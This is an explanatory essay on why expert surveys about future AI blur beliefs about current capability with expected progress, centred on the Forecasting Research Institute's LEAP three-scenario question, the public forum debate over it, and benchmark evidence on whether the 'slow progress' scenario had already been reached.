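# Telling Current AI Capabilities Apart from Expected Progress in Expert Surveys

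## What a question about future AI asks people to judge

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) collect forecasts from people who study AI, build it or have a good record of prediction. The organisers ask when machines will match humans at some task, or how capable AI systems will be in a given year, and publish the typical answer and the spread around it. Readers mostly want to know how fast the people closest to the field expect it to move.

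Suppose a survey includes the question "How good will AI be at bookkeeping by the end of 2030?" and offers three answers: it will help a bookkeeper, it will do most of a bookkeeper's work, or it will do all of it. Two respondents could choose the middle answer for different reasons, and the data would not show the difference. One thinks AI programs can already do most of the work and will stay at about that level. The other would not trust today's programs with even simple bookkeeping but expects them to improve enormously.

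Current capability is what AI systems can do at the time of the survey, or what a respondent believes they can do. Progress is the change in capability between the survey and a later date, and the future level is capability at that later date. The bookkeeping question is about a future level. It is a mixed question, meaning its single answer depends on both current capability and progress.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring (the pull of whatever number or option people see first) among the limitations of expert surveys. Even without these problems, an expert's answer to a question about 2030 would still combine two beliefs in one number, one about current AI capabilities and one about expected progress.

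### What "can do" means

Much disagreement about present AI comes from different readings of "can do". Capability is what a program could do if someone set it to work, and adoption is how widely people use it. A program may be good enough to keep a firm's books while hardly any firm uses it, because the law requires a human signature or the records are on paper. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since 2025, tells its panellists to consider "the development of AI capabilities, not adoption", as quoted in a critical forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. *AI Scenarios 2030*, the UK government's set of five futures for policymakers, charts capability and adoption on separate axes. Without some such distinction, a respondent who judges by her own office and one who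 reads test results will assess present AI differently, though neither is mistaken.

Reliability causes a similar split. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own. One model in it, GLM-5.3-Flash, attempted each of 48 tasks three times. It succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%. Two people reading these results would differ by 23 percentage points on how many of the tasks are within the model's reach if one counted every task it had done once and the other counted only those it got right every time.

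The gap grows with the number of attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight trials out of ten, and puts its chance of succeeding eight times in a row at 2.2%, because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials includes no failures. An estimate from ten trials is unreliable. An agent with a true success rate of 80% and independent attempts would succeed eight times in a row about 17% of the time (0.8⁸). Both figures are far below 80%. On the lenient measure, which requires at least one success in eight attempts, the same ten trials give 100%.

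The choice of standard also affects how much progress people think they have seen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats reliability as separate from capability and divides it into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in conditions, predictability (whether the system can predict when it is likely to fail) and safety (a limit on how bad the failures are). In its tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had yielded only small improvements in reliability. So a respondent who takes "can do" to mean "can do dependably" may see little progress over two years of model releases, while a colleague with the looser standard sees a great deal. If both then extend the trend they think they have seen, they will disagree about future progress as well as current capabilities.

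AI systems also have jagged capabilities, meaning they are strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The metaphor comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with knowledge workers by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* reports that in the experiment, AI raised workers' performance by as much as 40% on tasks within its abilities, but their performance fell by an average of 19 percentage points when they used it on a task beyond its abilities.

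Because AI capabilities are jagged, giving any single figure for "how capable AI is" requires deciding how much each task counts. Two people can agree on how well AI does every task and still give different figures, because one cares mostly about programming and the other about robots that can load a dishwasher.

### One answer for two beliefs

The relation between the three quantities is a sum:

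future level = current capability + progress

The equation is true by definition, because progress is the change in capability from one date to the other. The right side has two unknowns, current capability and progress, and the answer to a mixed question gives only their total.

An invented example shows how much the total can hide. In it, AI capability is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, and three people answer a survey that describes three scenarios for 2030: "slow progress" at 40, "moderate progress" at 60 and "rapid progress" at 90. Each person chooses the scenario closest to what they expect, even if none is very close. Survey designers can call this a best-match question.

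| Person | Present | Expected gain | Level in 2030 | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 5 | 45 | slow (40) |
| B | 15 | 30 | 45 | slow (40) |
| C | 15 | 5 | 20 | slow (40) |

A, B and C all pick the slow scenario, so the survey records a unanimous panel, even though they expect different things. A thinks the slow scenario has already happened and that little more will follow. B expects AI to triple its score, which few people would call slow. C expects AI to cover only a fifth of the distance from its current level to the slow scenario, and picks that scenario because it is the lowest option.

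C's problem comes from the choice of scenarios, and adding a fourth scenario at 20 would fix it. But no list of future levels can distinguish A from B, who agree about the level in 2030 and disagree about everything that leads to it. Even if the survey dropped the scenarios and asked for an exact number, both would write 45.

Someone who expects more progress can even pick a slower label. The midpoint between "slow" and "moderate" is 50, so anyone whose total falls below 50 picks "slow". A fourth person, D, puts the present at 48 and expects a gain of 5, which makes a total of 53. D therefore picks "moderate", while B, who expects six times as much progress, picks "slow".

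The scale oversimplifies AI capabilities. It ignores how uneven they are across kinds of work, and it treats a gain from 15 to 45 as equal to a gain from 60 to 90, which nobody can check. But a more detailed scale would not help separate beliefs about current capabilities from expected progress. With separate scales for ten kinds of work, a single answer would combine twenty beliefs, one about the current level and one about the expected gain on each scale.

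### Why the spread of answers does not help

A natural next thought is that the disagreement within a panel might show what the individual answers conceal. Statisticians measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance of a sum follows a standard identity:

Var(level) = Var(present) + Var(progress) + 2 Cov(present, progress)

The last term, the covariance, is positive when people who rate the present highly also tend to expect more progress, and negative when they tend to expect less. It could be positive because enthusiasts rate everything highly, or negative because people who think AI has already come most of the way see little room for more progress.

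Suppose the survey asked A, B and C for their exact levels and they answered 45, 45 and 20. The variance of those answers is about 139. The variance of their views of the present and the variance of their expected gains are each about 139 too, and the covariance between the two is about −69, so adding twice the covariance offsets one of the variances. The three people therefore disagree as much about the present as about progress, but the answers alone can't show this because other panels could give the same ones. Two people like B and one like C would give these answers while agreeing completely about the present, as would two people like A and one like C, who would agree completely about progress instead.

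Agreement in the answers is no safer to interpret than disagreement. On a panel of only A and B, both answer 45 and the variance is zero, even though they are 25 points apart on the present and 25 points apart on progress. Recruiting more people does not fix this, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of Var(level) but does not help determine the three terms on the right.

Asking the same people again doesn't fully solve the problem either. The 2026 review suggests that LEAP's repeated rounds with one panel may help distinguish genuine changes of mind from noise, which seems right. But if a panellist moves from "slow" to "moderate" between two rounds, this shows only that she now forecasts more capable AI overall. A new model may have raised her opinion of what AI can do now without changing her view of the years ahead, or she may expect faster progress while her opinion of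 current AI is unchanged. AI itself has also changed between the rounds, so her two forecasts start from different levels of capability.

Researchers can separate the sources of expert disagreement if they have collected information on each one. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used a variance decomposition to study why experts disagree about the economic consequences of AI. Their results suggest that the main source is different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and that disagreement about the pace of AI progress matters less. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), attribute roughly half of the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and roughly half to each expert's own uncertainty. This split does not separate judgments about current AI capabilities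 from expectations of progress, because experts can disagree or be unsure about either.

### Double-barrelled questions

Survey researchers have long warned against double-barrelled questions, which are closely related to mixed questions and combine two questions but allow only one answer. For example, an employee with good pay and terrible hours can't give one honest answer to "How satisfied are you with your pay and your working hours?" The experimental evidence is more divided than the textbooks, which treat such questions as a plain error.

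Menold (2020), in *Double Barreled Questions*, ran two randomized experiments in which some people got a double-barrelled question and others got a version with only one of its two parts. The average answers differed between versions, as did the statistical properties needed to treat the scores as measurements on a common scale. At least one of the single-part versions was more valid, meaning that it better measured what the researcher intended. Menold concludes that respondents may understand the two parts differently, and may focus on one and ignore the other. Menold and Raykov (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Item Stem Formulation and Criterion Validity*, randomly assigned people to three groups whose items contained different numbers of statements, and again found that the wording could change how valid the instrument was.

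The evidence from response times is less consistent. Bassili and Scott (1996), in *Response Latency as a Signal to Question Problems in Survey Research*, found that people took longer to answer double-barrelled questions than nearly identical repaired ones. Menold's respondents took no longer to answer double-barrelled questions, and in some comparisons were quicker. These findings may both hold, because someone who notices both parts of a question needs time to weigh them against each other, while someone who ignores one part saves time. If so, a quick, easy answer doesn't show that the question worked.

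The main counter-evidence comes from personality research. *Don't Keep It Too Simple* compared two versions of a standard 60-item personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, among 2,234 people in the United States and Britain. An expert group had cut 29 of the items down to a single part and put another 26 into simpler language. "Can be cold and uncaring", for example, became "Can be cold". The simplified items were easier to read, but they matched the intended structure of personality traits less well, and their scales were only about as internally consistent as the originals (an average of .85 against .86 on the usual coefficient). *Don't Keep It Too Simple* suggests that the second word had helped respondents interpret the first, because "uncaring" makes clear which sense of "cold" is meant.

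The lesson drawn there is that double-barrelled questions lie on a continuum, from those whose two parts are near-synonyms and support each other to those whose parts contradict each other. The personality study has no results for the contradictory end. Current capability and progress are not synonyms, and they can pull an answer in opposite directions, as they do for A and B. The good performance of "cold and uncaring" is therefore little evidence that a question about AI in 2030 will work well. Menold's findings are also hard to apply directly, because her comparison depends on dropping one part of the question and keeping the other, which a forecast does not allow.

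A mixed question differs most from the textbook case in being harder to spot and fix. In a question about pay and working hours, an editor can spot the "and" and strike out the hours. The bookkeeping question is grammatically a single question, and an editor can't strike out the present because every forecast rests on some view of it. In many fields this does no harm. People who forecast a country's population start from a census they all accept, so Var(present) and the covariance are both zero, and any spread in their forecasts comes from disagreement about change. AI has no equivalent of a census, so respondents start from their own estimates of what it can do now.

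Answers to mixed questions can still be useful. "45" is a clear answer to a question about the level of AI in 2030, and a reader who wants to know the level can use it. The difficulty begins when a survey designer or a reader attaches a word about speed to it. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, though not a survey, shows how easily this happens. It sorts its scenarios by whether the rate of advance will have slowed, continued or taken off by 2030, and then describes the first group by a level: "AI outperforms humans at a minority of cognitive tasks". Someone who believes that AI already does so will read that as a standstill, while someone who believes it is still far off will read it as a considerable advance. If a survey question used this pairing, B would have to choose between answering "slow", which fits the text, and "rapid", which probably fits the heading.

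## The three-scenario question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP includes a real example of a mixed question, and the survey's designers took part in a public argument about it. Murphy and colleagues describe a panel of 339 experts that FRI has surveyed monthly since June 2025. FRI chose people whom policymakers would be likely to consult: much-cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at the leading AI companies, and policy specialists. For comparison, FRI asks the same questions of 60 "superforecasters", who have unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,071,000 over two years to create the panel, according to its *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*.

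Most LEAP questions are about things FRI can later look up, such as the share of American electricity that goes to AI. But the first wave, in the summer of 2025, also included a question about AI progress in general, which is the one people argued about.

### Three futures for the end of 2030

FRI wrote three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labelled "slow progress", "moderate progress" and "rapid progress". AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario, it competes with the best human minds and can surpass them. Each description has several paragraphs of examples, which the table condenses.

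| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Customer service | Resolves most complaints, alongside a human team | Can replace nearly the whole team | No human outperforms AI |
| Research | Literature reviews at the level of a capable PhD student, but rarely new solutions to hard problems | Automated laboratories with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
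| Fiction | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Novels of prize-winning quality |
| Music | A 3-minute song as good as a major label's release | A 5-minute song as good as the labels' best | An album as good as the Grammy Album of the Year |
| Driving | No car drives itself everywhere a person could | Such cars exist | They are 99.9% safer than human drivers and can leave the road |
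| Household robots | Make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any American home as fast and reliably as most people | Do so in any home in the world, faster than most people, and fix the plumbing |

Besides telling respondents to consider capabilities and not adoption, FRI told them to count a capability only if some AI system had it at a reasonable price and was reliable. A reasonable price meant that the computing cost was no more than a suitable professional's 2025 salary for the same amount of time. FRI said that reliability would depend on context but would usually mean being at least as reliable as people who did the task professionally in 2025. Respondents were therefore not supposed to count a task just because an AI system had once managed it, or could manage it at enormous expense. They still had to decide how often the AI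 of 2025 met the standard.

In its instructions, FRI also acknowledged that reasonable people might disagree about what counts as slow, moderate or rapid progress, and might expect slow progress in some capabilities and faster progress in others. It asked respondents to choose the scenario that, "in sum", best represented their views.

The three scenarios have labels about speed, but their descriptions are about a level of capability. Nothing in the slow scenario's description depends on how quickly AI reached that level. The main question also mixed the two by asking about the "general level of AI progress". FRI plans to resolve it by asking the panel in December 2030 which scenario best matches "the level of AI capabilities progress to date", which has the same problem and gives no starting date. One panellist could measure progress from 2025, another could measure it from the release of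 ChatGPT in 2022, and a third could ignore the labels and compare the AI of 2030 with the descriptions.

In 2025, FRI asked respondents to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than to pick one themselves. This added a separate difficulty, which emerged about a week into the dispute.

### What the panel answered

On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", 28% to choose "slow" and 49% to choose "moderate". Murphy and colleagues use medians for most questions, but they report averages here because each person's three percentages add up to 100 and averages preserve that total. The average for "rapid" was 14% among superforecasters and 26% among the public, one of the few cases in which the public expected faster progress than the experts. The experts differed a good deal. The middle half put "rapid" at between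 10% and 30%, and the top tenth put it at 50% or more.

Respondents could explain their answers, and the published explanations show that they read the question in different ways. One person who leaned towards "slow" thought that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. This argument is about speed and makes no claim about what AI will be able to do in 2030. Someone who leaned towards "rapid" focused instead on the level of capability, writing that the scenario "essentially describes AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work) and giving 2030 as their median date for it.

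Respondents also disagreed about how far AI was from the scenarios. One who favoured "moderate" thought it "sounds completely achievable even today" if businesses made proper use of the newest systems, though they were less sure about the robots. Another, who favoured "slow", thought that the moderate and rapid scenarios would both require "a massive paradigm shift in AI technology". They chose different scenarios at least partly because they had different views of the AI of 2025.

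In the summary of the first version of the white paper, Murphy and colleagues presented the 28% as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". This paraphrase is fair only if the slow scenario roughly describes what AI could do in 2025. It fits person A from the invented survey but is badly wrong for B, who expects AI to triple its score. FRI had no record of how many of its experts resembled each, so it had no grounds for calling the answer a plateau.

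### The argument over the slow scenario

FRI released the white paper on 10 November 2025. Four days later, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*. Bouchard had learned of the results in an exchange where someone from FRI cited them as a reason to think AGI by 2030 more likely.

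Bouchard's main objection was that the slow scenario was already very advanced. In Bouchard's reading, it described something "either nearly AGI or AGI outright", because AI would automate much of the work of programmers, customer service staff, personal assistants and travel agents. A respondent who, like person C, expected AI to improve only a little by 2030 would have no suitable option. Bouchard would have preferred a lowest scenario in which progress more or less stops or continues only in modest steps. Bouchard also worried that the options might anchor respondents, who may raise their idea of what is normal if the survey presents a large advance as the slow case.

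Bouchard cited the slow scenario's household robots as evidence that the scenario was ambitious. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site that Bouchard considers optimistic about AI, did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the Metaculus question has requirements that FRI's scenario lacks, as Bouchard acknowledged in a later comment. FRI's robots are slow, work only in some homes and need occasional help. Robots are also only one part of the scenario, so a late date for them does not show that the programming or writing abilities it describes were far away.

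Benjamin Tereick, who disclosed that he had recommended a major grant to FRI that year, read the same text and came to nearly the opposite view. Most of the capabilities in the slow scenario seemed to him "pretty close to what we already have in 2025". Where Bouchard saw AI largely taking over several kinds of work, Tereick saw AI that could do some of the tasks in those jobs without replacing the people who did them. Connacher Murphy, the white paper's first author, then joined the discussion and mentioned that some people went further than Tereick and held that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. (Whether they were right is a question of evidence about 2025, capability by capability.)

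Another commenter, whom Bouchard later identified as Toby Crisford, found this hard to believe. Crisford said the scenario would require AI that fully automates half of freelance programming jobs that take under eight hours, does anything a competent assistant can do in an hour, resolves most customer complaints and writes hit songs. This list is a little more demanding than FRI's text, which limits the assistant's tasks to well-defined ones and requires a song only as good as a typical major-label release. Small differences like these probably explain part of why Crisford disagreed with the people who thought the scenario had already come true.

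But Crisford also identified the underlying problem, which was that disagreements about current capabilities and about progress were "getting blurred in the single question". He suggested that FRI define slow progress as no significant improvement on 2025 capabilities, perhaps with much wider adoption, and ask separately what people thought AI could already do. The new definition would not be enough on its own, because for the respondent who believed that moderate progress was achievable "even today", a future with no improvement would match both the new slow scenario and the existing moderate one.

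Tereick argued that the results counted against Bouchard, because if most panellists had seen the slow scenario as a very high bar, they would have given it more than 28%. This does not follow, because a panellist can believe that the slow scenario is far beyond today's AI and still expect AI to pass it by 2030. On the invented scale, someone who puts the present at 15 and expects a gain of 45 arrives at 60, which is exactly the moderate scenario. Her figure for "slow" is low because she expects a large gain, so it is not evidence of how advanced she thinks the slow scenario is.

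He later settled on a narrower claim, that most respondents did not find the slow scenario "wildly off" as a floor for what to expect. This claim is about the level of AI in 2030, which is what the scenarios describe, and the results give it some support. However, anchoring could have produced the same results. FRI's text introduced the moderate scenario as a "middle-of-the-road future", which may have attracted people who were unsure. Bouchard pointed out that if 95% had gone to "slow", a defender could have argued that respondents had seen past the framing, so the results could be used to defend the question whatever people answered.

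A split-ballot experiment measures anchoring by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. Bouchard cited a 2023 FRI survey to warn how large such effects can be. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds of one in some number and saw lightning strikes and similar events as examples. Bouchard also cited the AI Impacts surveys, where asking about "tasks" and "occupations" produced very different dates. Murphy replied that very small probabilities are hard to elicit for reasons of their own, and that FRI was testing framing effects within LEAP. Murphy's first point seems a reasonable answer to the extinction example, because nobody expects a 750,000-fold error in a figure like 23%, but the size of the effect in the scenario question is still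 unknown.

### FRI's defence of the question

Murphy's replies under Bouchard's post contain the fullest defence of the question, though Murphy noted that forum comments by FRI staff are not official positions. Murphy argued that any set of scenarios has to compromise between being short and being complete, because describing every plausible future would take many scenarios and respondents would have to read them all. FRI had deliberately kept this question short. Murphy largely stood by the question but agreed that FRI should improve how it presented the results.

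Much of the defence relies on the phrase "best matching". Murphy and Tereick both argued that it covers outcomes beyond either end of the scale, since a future with less progress than the slow scenario would still match that scenario best. They are right, so person C can answer without breaking any rules, but the answer is hard to use. On the invented scale, every outcome below 50 counts as "slow", which for someone who puts the present at 15 includes both a complete standstill and a gain of 34 points. FRI could report the answer as "closest to the slow scenario", but not as a plateau or any other particular outcome. Bouchard added that the phrase does not reduce anchoring, since people read the three descriptions before deciding which matches best.

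Murphy also said that the question was never meant to capture "extreme" possibilities, and explained that the word referred only to outcomes beyond the ends of this scale. For respondents who think that the AI of 2025 falls well short of the slow scenario, no change at all is beyond the lower end. They therefore had no way to report a forecast of no change, which forecasters often treat as the natural starting point.

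The jagged-capability caveat supports the defence more than Bouchard allowed. Bouchard thought it only spelled out what "best matching" already meant. Murphy explained that FRI did not require AI to have every capability in a scenario, which helps explain the opinion Crisford found so strange. Someone can consistently hold that the AI of 2025 already matches the slow scenario best even if no robot can yet load a dishwasher, because strong performance in programming may make up for that. Without the caveat, people who expected uneven progress might not have known how to answer.

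However, the caveat concerns differences between capabilities, so it does not address the dispute over the difference between the present and the future. FRI also gave no rule for weighing programming against robots, so each respondent had to choose their own. The caveat makes the question easier to answer honestly, but it also makes the answer depend on another unrecorded judgment.

Crisford proposed a separate question about the present. Murphy responded that FRI had already developed and tested versions of the three-scenario question with "a section on current capabilities", a baseline section in which respondents say what AI can do now before they forecast. Murphy said FRI left it out of the final survey because of survey burden, the time and effort that a survey demands, which can make answers worse.

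Survey length is a real concern. Respondents already spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, and the scenario question took up three and a half pages. But Murphy did not say how long the tested section was, whether it changed people's forecasts, or how much the extra length worsened their answers, so readers cannot judge whether FRI made the right decision. The added length would also depend heavily on the design. A section that covered programming, music, driving and robots one at a time would be long. Asking which of the three scenarios best matched AI today would require only one more answer, and respondents would already have read the scenarios. This single rating would be crude, but it would have separated many people like A from people like B.

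In the same wave, FRI also asked panellists to name the main cognitive limitations of AI systems in 2025 and to predict which ones experts would name by 2030. These two questions separate current capabilities from expected progress, which the scenario question does not. Panellists answered with lists in their own words, so the change between the two answers can't be calculated by subtraction. A researcher could still compare each panellist's 2025 list with their scenario forecast, and might learn which of the people who favoured "slow" had a low opinion of current AI.

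Murphy also described LEAP as a portfolio in which other questions make up for the weaknesses of this one. Many of them have measurable outcomes, which leave less room for disagreement about what AI can already do. One example, in the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, is accuracy on a set of hard programming problems. Murphy acknowledged that such questions give a less complete picture of AI's abilities. Murphy singled out one broader question, based on the technological Richter scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by their effect on society. FRI asked how likely AI was to reach each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. Level 5 is a successful product such as a leading brand of windscreen wipers, level 8 is comparable to electricity, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

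This scale has plenty of room at the bottom, so it meets Bouchard's objection that forecasters with low expectations had no suitable option, but it does not meet Crisford's objection. Murphy and colleagues report that forecasters with low expectations often placed current AI at about level 5 or 6, while many with high expectations thought it had already reached level 7, and some argued for level 8. A forecast of level 8 for 2040 could therefore mean no change or a rise of three levels, and each level represents a much larger effect than the one below. The question is also about AI's effect on society, so the answers cannot supply missing data on capability.

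In reply to Crisford, Murphy said that "any expectation of the future necessarily includes some model of the present". This is true, but it doesn't adequately defend the question, because a reader needs to know that model to interpret the forecast. Murphy also said that reflecting a wide range of opinion is a feature of surveys. LEAP's figures show the range of opinion about 2030, but not the range of opinion about 2025 that affected those answers.

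How much this matters depends on how people use the results. Murphy and colleagues used the 23% for "rapid" to argue that the panel expected slower progress than the heads of AI companies, who had predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. Those predictions and the rapid scenario both describe a level of capability reached by a given date. The rapid scenario is also so far beyond the AI of 2025 that few respondents could have thought it had already arrived. A mixed question is therefore good enough for this comparison, apart from the problem with percentages of panellists, but not for the claim about a plateau, which requires knowing how far the panel thought AI had to go to reach the slow scenario.

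### A forecast of a future vote

FRI asked for percentages of panellists because nobody will be able to look up in 2030 whether progress was "rapid". It therefore used a metaprediction, a forecast of what a panel will say later. The panel's vote in December 2030 will provide a definite result, and FRI can reward forecasters who came close to it. A metaprediction is different from a probability, but FRI at first reported it as one. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of a world that most closely mirrored the rapid scenario. *Introducing LEAP*, FRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, also originally described the 23% as a chance. Journalists reported the finding in a similar way. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* said that the experts "gave" that figure to the technology leaders' timeline.

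Bouchard raised the problem on 20 November with an example about a volcano. Suppose a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a certain volcano has erupted. The true figure will be close to 0% or 100%, because volcanologists will know whether it has. Someone who thinks an eruption has a 51% chance might answer 100%, as the most likely result, or 51%. Bouchard could not tell which answer respondents were supposed to give in a survey like FRI's.

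The pseudonymous forum writer titotal took up the argument and distinguished three questions that FRI had conflated. The main text of the white paper gave the results as the probability that progress would be rapid. A footnote described them as the probability that the panel would choose "rapid", which titotal took to mean that "rapid" would be the panel's most common choice. In the survey, FRI had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid".

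These can have different answers even for a person who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, an expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly call slower progress rapid 20% of the time. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

If she reports 36% and a reader takes it as her probability of rapid progress, the reader overstates her belief by more than half.

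For the question that FRI actually asked, the best answer also depends on how FRI scores it. According to titotal, FRI uses squared error, so the penalty grows with the square of the distance between forecast and result. The best forecast under this rule is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

expected share for "rapid" = sum over possible futures of (probability of that future × share of the panel that would call it "rapid")

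Under squared error, the right answer to Bouchard's question about the volcano is 51%, because the average of a 51% chance of 100 and a 49% chance of 0 is 51. If the penalty were the distance between forecast and result, the right answer would be 100%. A panellist who did not know the scoring rule could not tell which answer to give, and the question only referred respondents to separate instructions about the scoring methods that FRI "may use".

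By the same formula, a predicted share equals a probability if the panel is certain to be unanimous and correct, as with the volcano. The two differ when the panel is likely to be divided. A forecaster who is certain how capable AI will be in 2030 could still give exactly the average expert's answer, 28% for "slow", 49% for "moderate" and 23% for "rapid", if she expects her colleagues to split that way over what to call it.

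The panel's experts disagreed in 2025 about whether the moderate scenario was already within reach, so they will probably be divided again when they judge the AI of December 2030. Disagreement about current capabilities therefore affects each forecast in two ways, because a respondent's answer depends on what she thinks AI can do in 2025 and on what she expects her colleagues to think of AI in 2030. One respondent predicted that public perception would remain divided whatever AI could do, because its uneven abilities would provide evidence for "conflicting viewpoints".

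Few respondents are likely to have worked through any of this. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, said in the forum discussion that he had thought the question was about the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He considered his mistake decent evidence that the question was too confusing to be useful. As titotal pointed out, the scenarios take up most of a respondent's attention, and FRI did not repeat the question after them. FRI may have added to the confusion with the jagged-capability caveat, which told respondents to select the scenario that best represented their own views, a few lines after the main question had asked them to predict other people's. The published averages probably combine answers to several different questions, in unknown proportions.

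Ezra Karger, who leads the LEAP project, gave titotal another reason for asking experts to predict the panel's answer. Even a stubborn expert who will say "rapid" whatever happens can make a useful forecast of what his colleagues will say, and FRI can reward him for getting it right. titotal accepted that this had some value but doubted that one question could separate an expert's view of AI from his view of his colleagues. Someone who says that there is a 50% chance of the panel choosing "rapid" may trust the panel and be unsure about AI, or may think that the panel will answer at random. The answer therefore mixes an opinion of other experts with the two beliefs about AI that the question already combined.

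FRI corrected the wording by early December, after a private exchange with titotal, changing three passages in the white paper and revising the forum announcement to match. In the corrected version, the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. titotal agreed that the rest of the report stood, but thought this question mattered more than being one of 18 would suggest, because only a handful dealt with AI progress in general and readers like to quote single findings. The published sentence is now true, but the correction doesn't show what the respondents had in mind when they answered.

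For future surveys, titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, as a later survey of economists did, and adding questions about how the panel will vote, which FRI could score. This would separate a respondent's view of AI from her view of the panel. But all of the suggested questions are about 2030, so A and B could still give identical answers. In a later wave, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), FRI asked panellists for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario. Dates have the same limit, because an early one can come from either a high opinion of current AI or an expectation of fast improvement.

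## Whether the slow scenario had already happened

According to Murphy, some people in 2025 believed that AI had already achieved the slow scenario. Bouchard, in a comment under titotal's post, put the chance of AI achieving it by the end of 2030 at well below 1 in 1,000. The two sides must have disagreed about what AI could do in 2025 or about what the scenario requires, and not just about future progress, because one side thought the scenario had already been achieved.

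At least five of the slow scenario's claims can be tested. They concern freelance programming, short assistant tasks, songs, customer complaints and household robots, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Freelance programming

In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the nearest large test of freelance work, collected 240 real projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. Each project included the client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. AI agents got the same brief and files. Three evaluators compared each AI's work with the professional's and decided by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

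The best agent, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, lists Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, at 3.75%, which is also far below half.

But most of the index is not software. It includes architecture, product design, video and audio, and leaves out back-end development (the parts of a program that users don't see) because evaluators could not easily judge it on their web platform. Mazeika and colleagues note that AI already did relatively well at software, research and writing, so 2.5% probably understates what it could do for a client who wanted code. Even so, if all six successes were programming projects, they would make up at least half of that category only if the index had 12 or fewer such projects, and most of the successes across all the agents were in creative work such as sound and images.

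Project length may not help explain the low score, even though the median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, reports that success rates in its 2026 results did not fall as the human's working time rose. The models failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some jobs in minutes that take a person hours. The update also says that longer tasks are harder for AI in coding. METR's time horizons, which estimate how long a software task can be before AI fails half the time, are based on that pattern.

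Scores rose quickly in 2026. Within eight months of the index's release, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3%, or about 99 projects, for the later model of that name, and scores between 17.9% and 21.3% for three others. Because Anthropic makes the model, its figure warrants more caution than one from the organisers.

Some of the rise came from a more generous test set-up. The leaderboard's standard budget had been $30 a project. For the 2026 update, the organisers allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, along with up to 24 hours and a desktop with over 30 professional applications. They also added a critic, a second AI agent that reviewed the work and sent it back for revision. The set-up had already mattered in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 1.7% using typed commands and 0.8% using a screen and mouse. The AI of 2025 may therefore have been more capable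 than tests showed, though these scores don't show how much more.

If Anthropic's figure is accurate, the programming claim is plausible for late 2026, because AI would be completing two-fifths of a set that includes many kinds of work that are harder for it than coding. The index does not support the claim for late 2025.

### An hour of an assistant's work

The assistant claim is easier to defend for 2025. It covers only well-scoped tasks that take a person an hour or less. Mazeika and colleagues themselves cite GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark from the same year, as showing that AI is near human parity on some tasks that many professions share, including writing, web search and administration.

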